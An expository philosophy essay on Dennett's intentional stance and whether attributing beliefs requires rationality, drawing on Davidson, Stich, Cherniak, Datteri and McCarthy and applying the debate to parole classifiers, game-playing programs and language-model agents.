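# Dennett's Intentional Stance, the Rationality Assumption and Machine Learning Systems

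## Dennett's three stances and the systems they are applied to

The intentional stance is a way of predicting what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent that acts on its beliefs and desires. People routinely do this with one another without noticing. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) named the practice. He argued that it also works on animals and some machines, and that people can use it on a machine without first settling whether the machine has a mind. His early paper on the idea, *Intentional Systems* (1971), uses a chess-playing computer as its main example.

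Machine learning has given the intentional stance a new use. Programs that nobody wrote line by line now help decide who gets parole, play board games better than any person, and carry out long programming jobs, and people want to know why such a program did what it did. The easiest answer is a belief-desire explanation, which cites what the system took to be true and what it was aiming at. Whether that answer is justified depends partly on what conditions a system must meet for the intentional stance to apply. Dennett worked out these conditions by comparing the stance with two simpler ways of predicting things.

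### The physical stance and the design stance

Someone taking the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its physical make-up and the laws of nature. People use it to predict that a branch will snap under the next snow, or that a computer won't respond because it isn't plugged in. In principle it works on everything, including the chess computer. With enough patience, one could trace the energy of each keystroke through the circuits until the machine printed its reply. Dennett called this "a pointless and herculean labor", because there are far too many physical variables for anyone to calculate with. In practice, people mostly use the physical stance when something has broken, because the other stances can't be used to predict a breakdown.

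Someone taking the design stance predicts a thing's behavior from its function, assuming it works as designed, without working through the physics. As Dennett observed in *True Believers* (1981), almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains brass wheels or silicon chips. This takes far less effort than a physical prediction, but it can fail when the thing malfunctions. Predicting what the clock would do if it were filled with liquid helium, for example, requires physics. Living things also count as designed, by natural selection, so a gardener who expects heavy pruning to thicken the foliage is taking the design stance.

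Someone using the design stance can predict a chess program's reply at different levels, by thinking about transistors and switches, about units that multiply and divide, or about larger parts that generate strategies and test their consequences. At every level, they assume that the parts work as they should. The design stance may not be a single stance, however. Vermaas, Carrara, Borgo and colleagues (2013), in *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, separate a version tied to an intentional designer from a purely teleological one. They conclude that, once these are separated, the design stance no longer sits between the physical and intentional stances in a hierarchy. The distinction matters somewhat for machine learning, where engineers know what they trained a program to do but often don't know what a particular part of it is for.

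### The intentional stance on a chessboard

By 1971, on Dennett's telling, the best chess programs had become too complex even for their own designers to predict from the design stance. An opponent's best hope was to ask what the best move would be and expect the machine to make it. Doing so takes on an extra assumption. The design stance assumes that the program runs as designed; the opponent now assumes that the design is also a good one. This is the rationality assumption: the system does what it ought to do, given the beliefs and desires that the predictor attributes to it. (Philosophers dispute whether attributing beliefs has to involve it.)

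*True Believers* describes the intentional stance as a procedure for predicting behavior. An observer first decides to treat the thing as a rational agent. The observer then works out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what desires it ought to have on the same grounds. Finally, the observer predicts that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs.

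The predictor does most of the reasoning in the two "ought" steps, and Dennett supplied rules for them. For beliefs, the predictor attributes to the system every truth that bears on its interests and that its experience has made available to it. A false belief needs a special explanation, which will consist mostly of true beliefs. For example, someone wrongly thinks there is a snake on the barstool because he rightly thinks that he seems to see one. For desires, the predictor starts with the basic ones (in people, survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain) and adds desires for whatever the system believes to be the best means to them. The predictor initially assumes that the system is perfectly rational and revises this downward as the evidence requires.

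The intentional stance relies on what an agent ought to believe and desire because beliefs and desires cannot be inferred from behaviour one at a time. Dennett's 1971 example is a man standing under a tree. His standing there is evidence that he believes it is raining only if he wants to stay dry, and evidence that he wants to stay dry only if he believes the tree will shelter him. Asking him doesn't solve the problem, because his answer is evidence only if he wants to tell the truth. Dennett therefore assumes that, by and large, people have the beliefs and desires they ought to have in their circumstances. Without this assumption, the same behaviour fits many combinations of beliefs and desires.

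To predict a chess computer's next move with this procedure, the predictor attributes beliefs and desires to it. Its beliefs will include where every piece stands and which moves are legal. If the program can register facts about its opponent, they may also include those, such as Dennett's own inability to see four moves ahead and his weakness for exchanging knights and bishops. Its desires range from checkmate, the highest priority, down to winning pieces and defending its own. The predictor then ranks the legal moves from wisest to most foolish and expects one near the top. Capturing a knight might look like an obvious choice to a beginner, but if it opens a line of play that leads to the loss of the computer's rook, the predictor ranks it much lower and expects the computer not to do it.

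The intentional stance usually narrows the options to a shortlist. Dennett guessed that perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical chess position have any merit, and the stance singles out one only when that move is more or less forced. Even so, it rules out most legal moves with very little effort. Similarly, nobody can predict the exact words of a politician's speech, but it may be easy to predict which side the politician will take.

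Predictions of this sort are fragile, and the 1971 paper gives several reasons. The predictor may not know what information or goals the machine has. The machine's goals may not determine a single best move. The program may contain a flaw that the predictor cannot foresee by assuming good design. The predictor may also be worse at chess than the machine. This last difficulty has grown since Dennett wrote. A grandmaster playing a program far stronger than any human often cannot predict its next move, but can predict with great confidence who will win.

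When a prediction fails, people at first keep assuming that the other party is rational. They revise their view of what it knows (he must not have heard, she can't have seen the sign) or how much it cares about one goal relative to another. They conclude that it is not rational enough for the method only after repeated failures, and then, Dennett wrote, they slide back to the design stance. This habit is sensible with people, who usually do have a reason for what they do. But it is also risky, because a predictor who can keep adjusting beliefs and goals after the event can explain almost any behavior.

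Dennett described the trade-off between the three stances in a footnote to *Real Patterns* (1991). When their predictions conflict, the physical stance is more reliable than the design stance, which is more reliable than the intentional stance. But the more reliable stances require more computation, usually too much to be practical, and carry over less easily from one system to another. The choice of stance depends on the task. The same person can, without contradiction, treat the chess computer as a rational opponent during a game, as a design when improving the program and as a physical object when repairing it.

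### Intentional systems, and what may be inside them

*True Believers* defines an intentional system as anything whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance. The adverbs are meant to exclude trivial cases. One could credit a lectern with the belief that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and a desire to remain there, and correctly predict that it will stay put. But everyone already knew that, so the belief and desire add nothing. It is harder to say exactly where the useful cases begin, and Dennett was willing to include things as simple as a thermostat.

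The definition sets no requirement for internal structure. Dennett wrote in *Precis of the intentional stance* that a system of this kind qualifies "whatever its innards". Saying that the chess computer believes its rook is in danger does not imply that its memory contains an item meaning "my rook is in danger", though it may. Many philosophers and psychologists have thought that people must have something like such items, and that thinking runs on sentences in a "language of thought" coded in the brain. Dennett considered this a promising scientific hypothesis and expected some loose version of it to turn out true, but he objected to treating it as guaranteed. He thought there was already good empirical support for the claim that people's behaviour follows a pattern of beliefs and desires. Theаdditional claim that a matching pattern inside the head produces this behaviour needs its own evidence.

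Dennett also thought a system's internal workings mattered. A system that can be moved between settings, learn about the same fact through several senses and act on it in many ways needs a great deal of internal organisation. Once the stance predicts such a system's behaviour, researchers have good reason to look for inner states that serve as representations.

Dennett pointed out in 1971 that because an intentional prediction assumes nothing specific about a system's machinery, its success does not confirm any particular account of that machinery. He compared using intentional language in a theory to taking out a loan of intelligence. A theorist who says that one part of a brain sends a "message" to another has assumed something clever enough to read the message, and must later repay the loan by describing a mechanism that does the reading without any cleverness. Accurate prediction is therefore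 not enough for anyone who wants to know why a system decided as it did. That requires a faithful explanation, meaning one that cites the factors that actually produced the output.

Dennett is hard to pin down on whether the chess computer really has beliefs, and readers have taken him in two ways. One reading is that he is an instrumentalist, who holds that beliefs and desires are useful fictions, good only for making predictions. The 1971 paper can be read that way. In it, Dennett speaks of treating the computer "as if" it had beliefs and desires, and remarks that calling them beliefs, belief-analogues or "Intentional whatnots" makes no difference to the predictions. For a while he called himself an instrumentalist. Stich, in *Connectionism, Realism, and realism*, a commentary on Dennett's book *The Intentional Stance* (1987), reports that Dennett later thought the word "instrumentalism"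 had been "a tactical error" and described himself as having been a sort of realist all along.

Dennett illustrates the realist side of his view with a story in *True Believers*, built on an objection by the philosopher Robert Nozick. In the story, Martians are so good at physics that they can predict everything on Wall Street particle by particle. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and foresee each motion of his fingers on the telephone and each vibration of his vocal cords. Dennett argued that if they don't also see him as someone who wants to buy shares, they miss something that is objectively there. Countless other finger movements, by countless other people, would have had the same effect on the market, and what those movements have in common can be seen only in terms of beliefs and desires. Anyone can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well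 it would work is an objective fact.

Dennett's view is a mild realism. He thought that when people deceive themselves or hold contradictory opinions, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe, and two interpretations of the same person may do equally well while disagreeing on some points. In *Real Patterns* he placed himself between Jerry Fodor, for whom beliefs are structures in the brain, and Richard Rorty, for whom the pattern exists only in the eyes of the beholders, and declined to say whether his view was a kind of instrumentalism or a kind of realism. It is now usually called interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if treating it as rational and as having them predicts or explains its behaviour well enough. If that is right, "the program believed he would reoffend" can be literally true of a machine. An instrumentalist could use the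 same sentence to make the same forecasts but regard it as a convenient way of speaking. Neither position so far includes a claim about how the program computes its answer.

### Three machine learning systems

Programmers wrote the rules that Dennett's chess computer follows. In machine learning, engineers instead write a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and a procedure that changes those numbers until the program does well at some task. Three systems built this way, each trained in a different way, will serve as examples.

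A classifier is a system trained on labelled examples to assign new cases to categories or scores. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, lists bail and parole hearings among its uses, along with medical diagnosis, loan applications and passport checks. To build one for parole, engineers collect records of people whom parole boards released in the past. Each record pairs a list of facts x (age, number of earlier convictions and so on) with a label y, say 1 if the police arrested the person again within two years and 0 if they did not. A simple classifier multiplies each fact by a weight, adds up the results with a constant b, and squeezes the total into a probability:

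s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Training starts from arbitrary weights and repeatedly adjusts them to bring the computed probabilities closer to the recorded labels. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it ends with weights of 0.3 for each earlier conviction and −0.05 for each year of age, and with b = 0. A thirty-year-old applicant with four convictions then gets s = 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3, which gives a probability of about 0.43. The tool might report this as "medium risk". The label records arrests, which are not the same as crimes. The parole board sees the score, but the classifier does not itself grant or refuse parole.

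A game player trained by reward learns from the results of its own moves, with no labelled examples of good play. Its engineers specify a reward function, a numerical statement of how desirable each outcome is: in chess, 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. What the program learns is a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, usually in the form of a probability for each available move. At first it plays more or less at random. After each game the training procedure adjusts the weights so that moves which led to wins become likelier and moves which led to losses become rarer, and it repeats this over a vast number of games, often with the program playing against itself. Where rewards arrive along the way instead of only at the end, the quantity to maximise is the expected value of a sum such as

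r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

in which each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Researchers often treat the reward function as the formal counterpart of desires. It's worth keeping in mind, though, that the reward belongs to the training procedure. The finished player can run without it, and whether anything inside the player corresponds to it is a separate question, of just the kind Dennett left open.

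A language model is first trained on text. Given a stretch of writing, the model computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the piece that came next. Repeating this across a large part of the written record produces a program that can continue almost any document plausibly, including a conversation. Developers then train it further on examples of helpful answers and by reward, based on people's ratings or on automatic checks such as whether a piece of code runs. To turn the model into an agent, they place it in a loop. A surrounding program gives the model a task in words, carries out the commands the model writes (search the web, edit a file, run a test), adds the results to the text and calls the model again, until the task is finished or the loop hits a limit.

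Such an agent also produces sentences about what it is doing and why, unlike a chess program or a parole score. Dennett wrote in 1971 that talking systems raise "special problems and opportunities" for anyone attributing beliefs, because it is natural to take a speaker's word for what the speaker believes. On his account, this makes sense only if the speaker's beliefs are mostly true and it mostly believes what it claims to believe. He thought evolution had secured both conditions in humans. A language model instead learned to talk about reasons from human writing, and then from ratings and checks.

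Most such systems are opaque, meaning that their computation is too complex for a person to follow from input to output. The toy parole score above is an exception, since anyone can check it by hand. Zerilli grades systems by how much of their working a trained person can take in. Someone can hold a simple linear model in mind all at once. Nobody can do that with a very long list of rules or a large collection of decision trees that vote, but an expert can still inspect the parts. A deep neural network passes its inputs through many layers of weighted sums and lets them interact at every layer, and even inspecting its parts reveals little. Zerilli puts humans in the same class as deep networks. He ties the boundary to linearity, which doesn't quite fit his own examples, because voting trees are not linear, but the rough ordering seems right.

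The developers of a neural network can print every weight and reproduce every multiplication, but they cannot explain what each part contributes to the result, because no person chose the weights individually and few of them have a function that anyone could name. This problem is separate from secrecy, and publishing the files would not solve it. Almost all modern game-playing programs and language models are neural networks. Parole tools need not be, and a simple one may be fully open to inspection.

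The physical stance is impractical for a large network, and the design stance offers little because engineers can often state the training objective but not much more. Someone trying to predict the network is therefore in nearly the same position as the chess computer's opponent in Dennett's example. But Dennett expected the intentional stance to work when prediction from the other stances is impractical and there is also reason to suppose that the system's design is close to optimal for its goals. A network's opacity makes the other stances impractical, but it has no bearing on whether the design is close to optimal.

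## Must attributing beliefs assume rationality?

Dennett's procedure uses the rationality assumption both to choose which beliefs and desires to attribute and to link them to an action. Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, illustrates both uses with a robot vacuum cleaner whose battery light comes on just before it turns towards the kitchen. Someone explaining the turn already knows what the robot did, and looks for beliefs and desires that would make the turn sensible: the robot believes that its battery is low and that its docking station is in the kitchen, and it wants to recharge. To predict the robot's next movement, one must instead start from what it ought to believe and want, and then assume that it will act sensibly.

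Philosophers disagree about whether anything other than rationality could do these jobs, and the answer affects what people can conclude from a machine's mistakes. If having beliefs requires being rational, evidence that a language model reasons badly is also evidence that it has no beliefs. If having beliefs doesn't require being rational, even a senseless decision could have a true belief-desire explanation, such as that the agent knew the file was the only copy, wanted to keep it, and deleted it anyway.

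### The argument from charity

The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) gave the best-known argument that interpreters cannot avoid assuming rationality. Consider a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language assent to a sentence. What the speaker means by it depends on what he believes, but the linguist's main evidence about his beliefs is what he says. Davidson proposed assuming that the speaker is mostly right about his surroundings and mostly consistent, then looking for the meanings and beliefs that best fit that assumption, an approach known as the principle of charity. W. V. Quine had proposed the principle for translation, as a reason to reject any dictionary on which people keep assenting to plain contradictions, and Davidson extended it to beliefs and desires in general.

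Davidson thought that an interpreter who finds error everywhere no longer has grounds for saying what the speaker believes. *Minimal Rationality* (Cherniak, 1981) quotes him as saying that anyone who attributes beliefs is committed to finding "a large degree of rationality and consistency". Davidson also doubted that anyone could say what would show that a man preferred a to b, b to c and c to a at the same time. Dennett argued similarly in 1971 that crediting a mouse with beliefs is useless for predicting its behavior unless one also supposes that it believes what follows from them. Otherwise, nothing rules out the mouse doing something stupid, such as walking up to a cat it has just seen.

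These arguments show that an interpreter needs some limit on which combinations of beliefs and desires to consider, but they are less convincing as arguments that the limit has to be rationality. Dennett's man under the tree could in principle want to get wet and irrationally stay where he is. That is a poor interpretation, but rejecting it doesn't require a principle of charity. An ordinary preference for theories that predict more is enough, because this interpretation gives no idea of what the man will do when the rain stops or what he would say if asked. The same preference would favour an interpretation that includes regular irrationality, such as always overestimating the chance of bad news. People may still turn out to be mostly rational on this approach, but interpreters would discover this instead of assuming it.

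### Stich's lemonade seller and Dennett's reply

In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (first published in 1981), Stich (2011) points out that people attribute beliefs to bad reasoners all the time. In his example, a boy selling lemonade gives him two cents too little in change. On Dennett's account, Stich should first revise his view of what the boy knows or wants. But Stich supposes that the boy is not yet very good at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or means to cheat him.

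An astronaut who sends his craft into a spin may have miscalculated a setting, or may have forgotten to allow for an asteroid he could see through the window. In both explanations, he has beliefs but fails to use them well. If only ideally rational systems had beliefs, neither explanation would make sense. It would also make no sense to say that a man with a severe allergy to chocolate wants the bar at the checkout, and psychologists who study errors in reasoning would have to stop describing their subjects in terms of beliefs.

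Stich thought the difference between familiar and baffling failures mattered most for blame. Oscar, a safety engineer, fails to halt an operation that ends in an explosion. His data logically entailed an equation that any competent engineer would have recognised as a warning. He has an excellent excuse, because nobody could have known that the data entailed it until a mathematician proved the necessary theorem six months later. Otto, a junior employee, has memorised an instruction to evacuate the building when a red light flashes. If he says that he remembered the instruction and saw the light, but that ordering an evacuation never occurred to him, nobody will accept the excuse. People look for hidden motives or beliefs in cases like Otto's because they can't imagine failing in that way themselves. Stich concluded that people measure one another against themselves rather than against an ideal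 standard.

Dennett had also suggested that natural selection favours true beliefs and so makes evolved creatures largely rational. Stich replied that selection favours useful beliefs, which may be false. An animal that falls ill after one meal and then avoids everything similar will hold many false beliefs about food, but this does it little harm where other food is plentiful. Even a method that usually gives true answers need not be rational, since an invalid shortcut can work well in the environment where it evolved.

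Dennett (1981), in *Making Sense of Ourselves*, answered by filling in the details of the lemonade sale. The lemonade costs 12 cents, the customer pays with a quarter, and the boy hands back a dime and a penny. Dennett accepted that people can still use the boy's beliefs to predict that he will be surprised and embarrassed when he hears of the mistake, and will hand over two more cents. But it is hard to say exactly what the boy believed when he made it. He seems to believe that he gave the right change, but also that 25 minus 12 is 13, that a dime and a penny make 11 cents, and that 11 is not 13. One can drop a belief from the list, for instance by supposing that he thinks 25 minus 12 is 11, but then one has to explain how he came to think that. Dennett concluded that no account in terms of beliefs and desires makes complete sense of the slip, and that explaining it requires some other kind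 of theory.

This reply shows that beliefs can't explain the step where the boy goes wrong, but it doesn't show that he had no beliefs. Stich's own explanation, that the boy is bad at sums, cites a limited ability rather than a further belief. The two philosophers' views are therefore closer than they sound, since both combine beliefs with something else to explain the mistake. They disagree about whether a concept of belief built on ideal rationality can allow for this.

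Dennett also denied that rationality requires perfect logical consistency or deductive closure, which would mean believing everything that follows from one's beliefs. Dropping deductive closure resolves the Oscar case, since a rational engineer need not believe a consequence that nobody could have derived. This departs from the 1971 paper, in which having beliefs meant believing what follows from them. The astronaut who forgot about a visible asteroid is harder to accommodate, since he missed something easy.

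Dennett declined to define rationality. "What then do I say rationality is? I don't say," he wrote, in a passage that Datteri quotes. He reasoned that people judge any formal theory of rationality by whether its conclusions make sense to them, so the ordinary notion comes first and no formal theory can replace it. *Dennett's Compatibilism Considered* (Puttergill, 1997) quotes another passage, in which he described "rational" as "a general-purpose term of cognitive approval".

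Stich doubted that people share a notion of what a creature ought to believe that is definite enough to guide belief attribution. Sometimes they judge by logic or decision theory and sometimes by what would help the creature survive, and these standards can conflict. Often they have no view at all, for example on whether Descartes ought to have believed his theory of vortices, or whether a frog ought to believe that there is an insect to its right or only that there is food there. These questions are hard even to understand, and they are no easier when asked about a machine with no biological needs or natural environment.

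### Cherniak's minimal rationality

Cherniak started from successful predictions and asked how rational a creature must be for them to work. For example, Sherlock Holmes, looking for a hidden photograph, has Watson throw a smoke bomb into the room and shout "fire", correctly predicting that his opponent will run straight to the hiding place. The prediction works even if the opponent is sometimes forgetful or careless.

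Attributing beliefs would not work for a creature with no rationality at all. If believing something meant only being willing to assent to it, someone living below a dam could believe that the dam will break if it rains and that it is raining, want to stay alive, and yet neither conclude that the dam will break nor leave. From beliefs of this kind, we could predict when a person will say yes but almost nothing else.

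The opposite extreme, on which an agent takes every action that its beliefs make appropriate to its desires, fails for a different reason, which is that no finite creature could satisfy it. A belief has infinitely many consequences, most of them too long to state in a lifetime. Even a creature that drew only the useful ones would find most of mathematics trivial. One such consequence might be Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, which nobody had derived from the accepted axioms when Cherniak wrote. Cherniak thought that even a creature with the resources of a whole galaxy, and all the time until the heat death of the universe, would face this problem. Trying to meet the ideal would also be irrational, because searching for every hidden contradiction takes time from more urgent matters, including survival.

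Cherniak therefore proposed a minimal condition, that an agent with a particular set of beliefs and desires would attempt some, but not necessarily all, of the actions that seem appropriate given those beliefs and desires. The agent must also avoid enough of the inappropriate actions. Otherwise, a creature that moved at random would eventually do enough of the right things to qualify as holding any given set of beliefs. Parallel conditions require the agent to draw some of the useful inferences from its beliefs and to remove some of the contradictions among them.

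Dennett had considered something like this in 1971 and asked what could fix a standard below perfection. He thought that allowing a set amount of error would be like adding a rule to chess that any game with no more than k illegal moves is legal. Cherniak answered that the psychology of the particular creature fixes the standard, in particular which inferences it finds easy and which of its beliefs it is likely to consider together. It would be very strange for a man to have in mind both that he is playing the trumpet and that his trumpet playing angers the landlord, and still be unable to conclude that the landlord will be angry. It would be much less strange if he never considered the two thoughts together. The lemonade seller and the astronaut would both meet this standard, because a missed sum or a forgotten asteroid leaves the rest of their behaviour intact.

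Cherniak's minimal condition is the most plausible of the three, but it is less convenient than Dennett's method, which requires no knowledge of how a system works inside. Cherniak's condition requires at least a rough theory of which inferences are difficult for the system. People already have such a theory of one another, since they tend to find the same inferences hard. They have none for a language model, whose difficulties need not resemble theirs, so researchers would have to build one from tests. Language models are a greater problem for Stich's approach. If people attribute beliefs by comparison with themselves, a system that fails in inhuman ways may not count as a believer, however much it gets right.

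### Rationality without beliefs, and beliefs without rationality

Datteri argues that a person can treat a robot as rational without attributing mental states to it, or attribute mental states to it without treating it as rational.

Datteri uses the psychologist John Anderson's method of rational analysis to show that rationality does not require mental states. The method assumes that behaviour is an optimal adaptation to an environment. The analyst specifies the system's goal, models the parts of the environment that the system can detect, makes minimal assumptions about its computational limits, and calculates the best behaviour given these constraints. If the system behaves differently, the analyst revises the model and recalculates. For the vacuum cleaner, the goal might be to clean as much floor as possible on one charge, given a small memory and sensors that detect only nearby walls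 and dirt. Anderson, like economists, called behaviour "rational" if it was optimal, whatever process produced it. On this usage, a thermostat can have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature without desiring anything.

Dennett could question whether this does without mental states. He argued in 1971 that a computer's goals are the same kind of thing as desires, and that possessing information is the same kind of thing as believing. Possessing information in this sense takes more than storing it. A sheikh who owns the *Encyclopædia Britannica* but knows no English has its contents in his house but cannot use them. On Dennett's view, an analyst who assumes that a robot uses information about the room in pursuit of a goal has already attributed a simple belief and a simple desire to it. The disagreement is partly verbal and partly substantive. An interpretationist needs only successful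 prediction in these terms to attribute a desire, while someone who thinks a desire is a particular kind of inner state needs more.

Puttergill draws a related distinction between two senses of "rational". In the first, behaviour is rational if it generally serves the system's interests, however it comes about. In the second, the system must arrive at the behaviour by seeing what its beliefs and desires imply. The digger wasp *Sphex* leaves a paralysed cricket at the mouth of her burrow and goes in to check for danger. If an experimenter moves the cricket while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and checks again, and will do this repeatedly. Her routine serves her well in nature, so it is rational in the first sense. Most people who watched her repeat it would deny that it is rational in the second. The second sense matters more to someone asking why a system decided as it did,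 because it concerns how the behaviour came about.

Datteri argues that an observer can attribute beliefs to a robot without assuming that it is rational. The observer could instead use a law-like rule to connect the robot's beliefs to its actions, for example that if the robot wants to recharge and believes that its station is in a certain room, it will turn towards that room. This rule happens to describe sensible behaviour, but the observer can apply it without any notion of what is sensible.

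The rule could even describe a fallacy. Suppose a household robot believes that if today is Friday, it is laundry day. It also believes that today is laundry day, and it concludes that today is Friday. The inference is invalid, since laundry day might also fall on other days. But an observer who knows that the robot reasons this way can still predict its conclusion, and has to mention the robot's beliefs to do so. Datteri thinks this way of predicting belongs to none of Dennett's three stances, because the observer attributes beliefs and desires without assuming that the robot is rational. Datteri suggests treating it as a "mentalistic design stance".

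### Where the predictions differ

Two observers can agree on everything the vacuum cleaner believes and wants, yet predict different movements. For example, both might agree that it believes only that its battery is low and that the charging station is in the kitchen, and that it wants only to recharge. One observer predicts that it will take the most rational action. The other bases the prediction on law-like rules, which may include special rules for particular conditions.

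| Rules that the second observer applies | First observer expects | Second observer expects |
|---|---|---|
| Turn towards the room with the station | A turn towards the kitchen | A turn towards the kitchen |
| Under certain conditions, go the opposite way | A turn towards the kitchen | Movement away from the kitchen |
| Under certain conditions, slow down and keep going | A turn towards the kitchen | Slower movement in the old direction |
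| Under certain conditions, turn full circle and stop | A turn towards the kitchen | A full turn, then no movement |

If the robot drives away from the kitchen, the first observer can keep the rationality assumption by adding, as Datteri notes, the belief that a more powerful docking station stands in the dining room, on the opposite side. The observer must then expect the robot to head for the dining room from anywhere in the house, whereas a robot that merely follows a reversing rule should drive away from the kitchen even where that takes it further from the dining room. A few more trials would distinguish the two explanations, unless the first observer keeps adding beliefs.

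The observers can also disagree without any special rules. Suppose the nearest kitchen door is shut, the robot has registered this, and the only open route begins in the opposite direction. An observer using the simple turning rule would predict that the robot will face the kitchen and get stuck, while one who assumes rationality would predict that it will turn around and take the detour.

### Does an undefined rationality predict anything?

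Datteri's more serious charge is that the rationality assumption gives no precise predictions until someone defines rationality. Under decision theory, for example, the observer would list the available actions, estimate how likely each outcome is and how far it serves the system's goals, and choose the action with the highest expected value. Dennett specified none of this, and Datteri writes that Dennett never connected his theory to decision theory at all. That is a little too strong, since Stich quotes Dennett describing a future theory of intentional systems as "a close kin" of epistemic logic, decision theory and game theory. But Dennett's remark only indicates where a definition might come from, so the charge still needs an answer.

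A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows how far it goes. The robot is cleaning the hall when its battery runs low, and it wants both to finish the hall and to avoid running flat. Going straight to the docking station has a value of 0. Finishing the hall first has a value of 1 if the robot then reaches the station, and −10 if it runs flat on the way. An observer who knows only that the robot has both desires cannot say what it will do. But what that observer lacks is information about the robot's beliefs and the strength of its desires, which a defender of Dennett can supply without defining rationality. Suppose that the observer learns these values, and learns that the robot puts the risk of running flat at 5%. The expected value of finishing first is

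0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−10) = 0.45

This is more than 0, so a robot that maximises expected value will finish the hall, while one that avoids the worst possible outcome will go straight to the station. Both ways of choosing can reasonably be called rational, and the beliefs and desires are the same in each case. Datteri is right in this case that we can't predict which way the robot will go by assuming it will do the rational thing.

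A defender can reply that such cases are the exception. Both kinds of robot would take the detour around the shut door, and neither would turn full circle and stop in the hall. Dennett claimed only that the assumption usually narrows the options to a few. Some tasks also have their own standard of rationality. For the chess computer, Dennett took rationality to mean only optimal design relative to goals, constraints and information, and the rules of chess largely determine all three. A language model agent told to "tidy up this project" has no comparable standard, so Datteri's charge is stronger there.

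The defender can also ask where law-like rules come from. An observer who has watched the robot for a month may have good ones, including rules for its oddities, and will then predict it better than someone who assumes it is rational. But in a new situation, such as the first time the door is shut, that observer may have no rule to apply, while the rationality assumption still yields a prediction. Rules can also be so specific that mentioning beliefs is unnecessary. If the only rule is that a robot with a low battery turns left, crediting it with a belief about the kitchen adds nothing. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposed that belief and desire are legitimate concepts only where they unify episodes that otherwise have little in common. Datteri's turning rule passes this test to some degree, because it covers every room where the station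 might be. A set of arbitrary, unrelated rules would not pass, and the simplest way for many different episodes to have something in common is for them all to make sense given the same beliefs and desires.

Conceptual argument can therefore settle part of the dispute. Attributing beliefs to a system requires that they be dependably connected to what it does, but the connection need not be perfectly rational. A believer can make mistakes, and can even make the same fallacious inference every time. It is less clear whether most of its behaviour must make sense, though Cherniak and Bennett give good reasons to expect it.

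We cannot learn by argument alone which connection holds in a particular robot or language model. Observing its behaviour helps, but there is a mathematical proof that behaviour alone does not determine a system's goals. We also cannot learn by argument what people assume when they deal with machines. A pedestrian might think that a driverless car wants to avoid hurting anyone, but still step back because they doubt that it will act sensibly on that desire. Datteri complains that the questionnaires in this field measure whether people attribute such desires to machines, but neglect whether people expect machines to act sensibly on them.

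## How simple can a rational agent be?

The rationality assumption does little to exclude simple systems. If a thermostat is said to believe that the room is cold and to want it warm, then it always acts rationally, because it has too few beliefs and desires for them to conflict. Cherniak's minimal condition, which allows a believer to miss many inferences, is even easier to meet. Anyone who wants to deny that thermostats have beliefs therefore needs another requirement. An obvious candidate is that attributing the beliefs must be useful.

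### From the lectern to the thermostat

Dennett's lectern is also perfectly rational, since it "wants" to stay where it is and stays there. Dennett excluded it because its belief and desire predict nothing new, and because he had chosen them to fit behavior he already knew about. For people, animals and computers, the intentional stance often gives predictions that no other practical method can.

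Dennett accepted using the intentional stance even when the gain is small. He noted that in a place with late spring storms, it makes sense to plant apple varieties that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come. An electrician once told him that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one, so you can protect a water pump by giving the lightning a better and more obvious path. Dennett suspected that in some such cases the stance works for the wrong reasons, but he thought it interesting that it works at all.

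The computer scientist John McCarthy excluded inert objects differently. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) imagined a function B(s, p) that is true when a machine in state s believes the sentence p. Many such functions are possible for any machine, and McCarthy proposed criteria for comparing them as wholes. The beliefs should include some obvious consequences of one another, change sensibly as information comes in, and be as consistent as possible. Together with the machine's goals, they should account for as much of its behaviour as possible. If two functions do this equally well, the one that attributes fewer beliefs is better. A stone or a lectern never changes or does anything, so a function that gives it no beliefs already accounts for everything. Unlike Dennett's answer, this one doesn't depend on what the observer knew beforehand.

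McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat on when the temperature is a degree below the setting, turns it off at a degree above, and otherwise leaves it alone. The simplest function for ascribing beliefs to it allows only three: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. McCarthy added one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed to the thermostat no beliefs about its own beliefs, whether the heat is on, or who won the battle of Waterloo. The person describing the thermostat supplies the sentences that express its beliefs, and nothing inside the device has to correspond to the word "room".

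McCarthy admitted that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, and that he was partly trying to provoke. He did see some advantages, though. Thermostats measure temperature by various mechanisms, and the three beliefs stay the same across all of them. They can also help with repairs. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house got too hot, the question was whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold. (Neither did. A valve had stuck.)

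In 1980 the philosopher John Searle objected to the claim that thermostats literally have beliefs. He thought it was harmless to say that an automatic door "knows" when to open, and that people talk this way because they treat their tools as extensions of their own purposes. But he held that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that implies otherwise is false. He asked what it would take for a piece of metal on the wall to have beliefs that could be strong or weak, nervous or secure, superstitious or rational. He added that if thermostats have beliefs, so do telephones and light switches, and the theory no longer explains what is special about minds.

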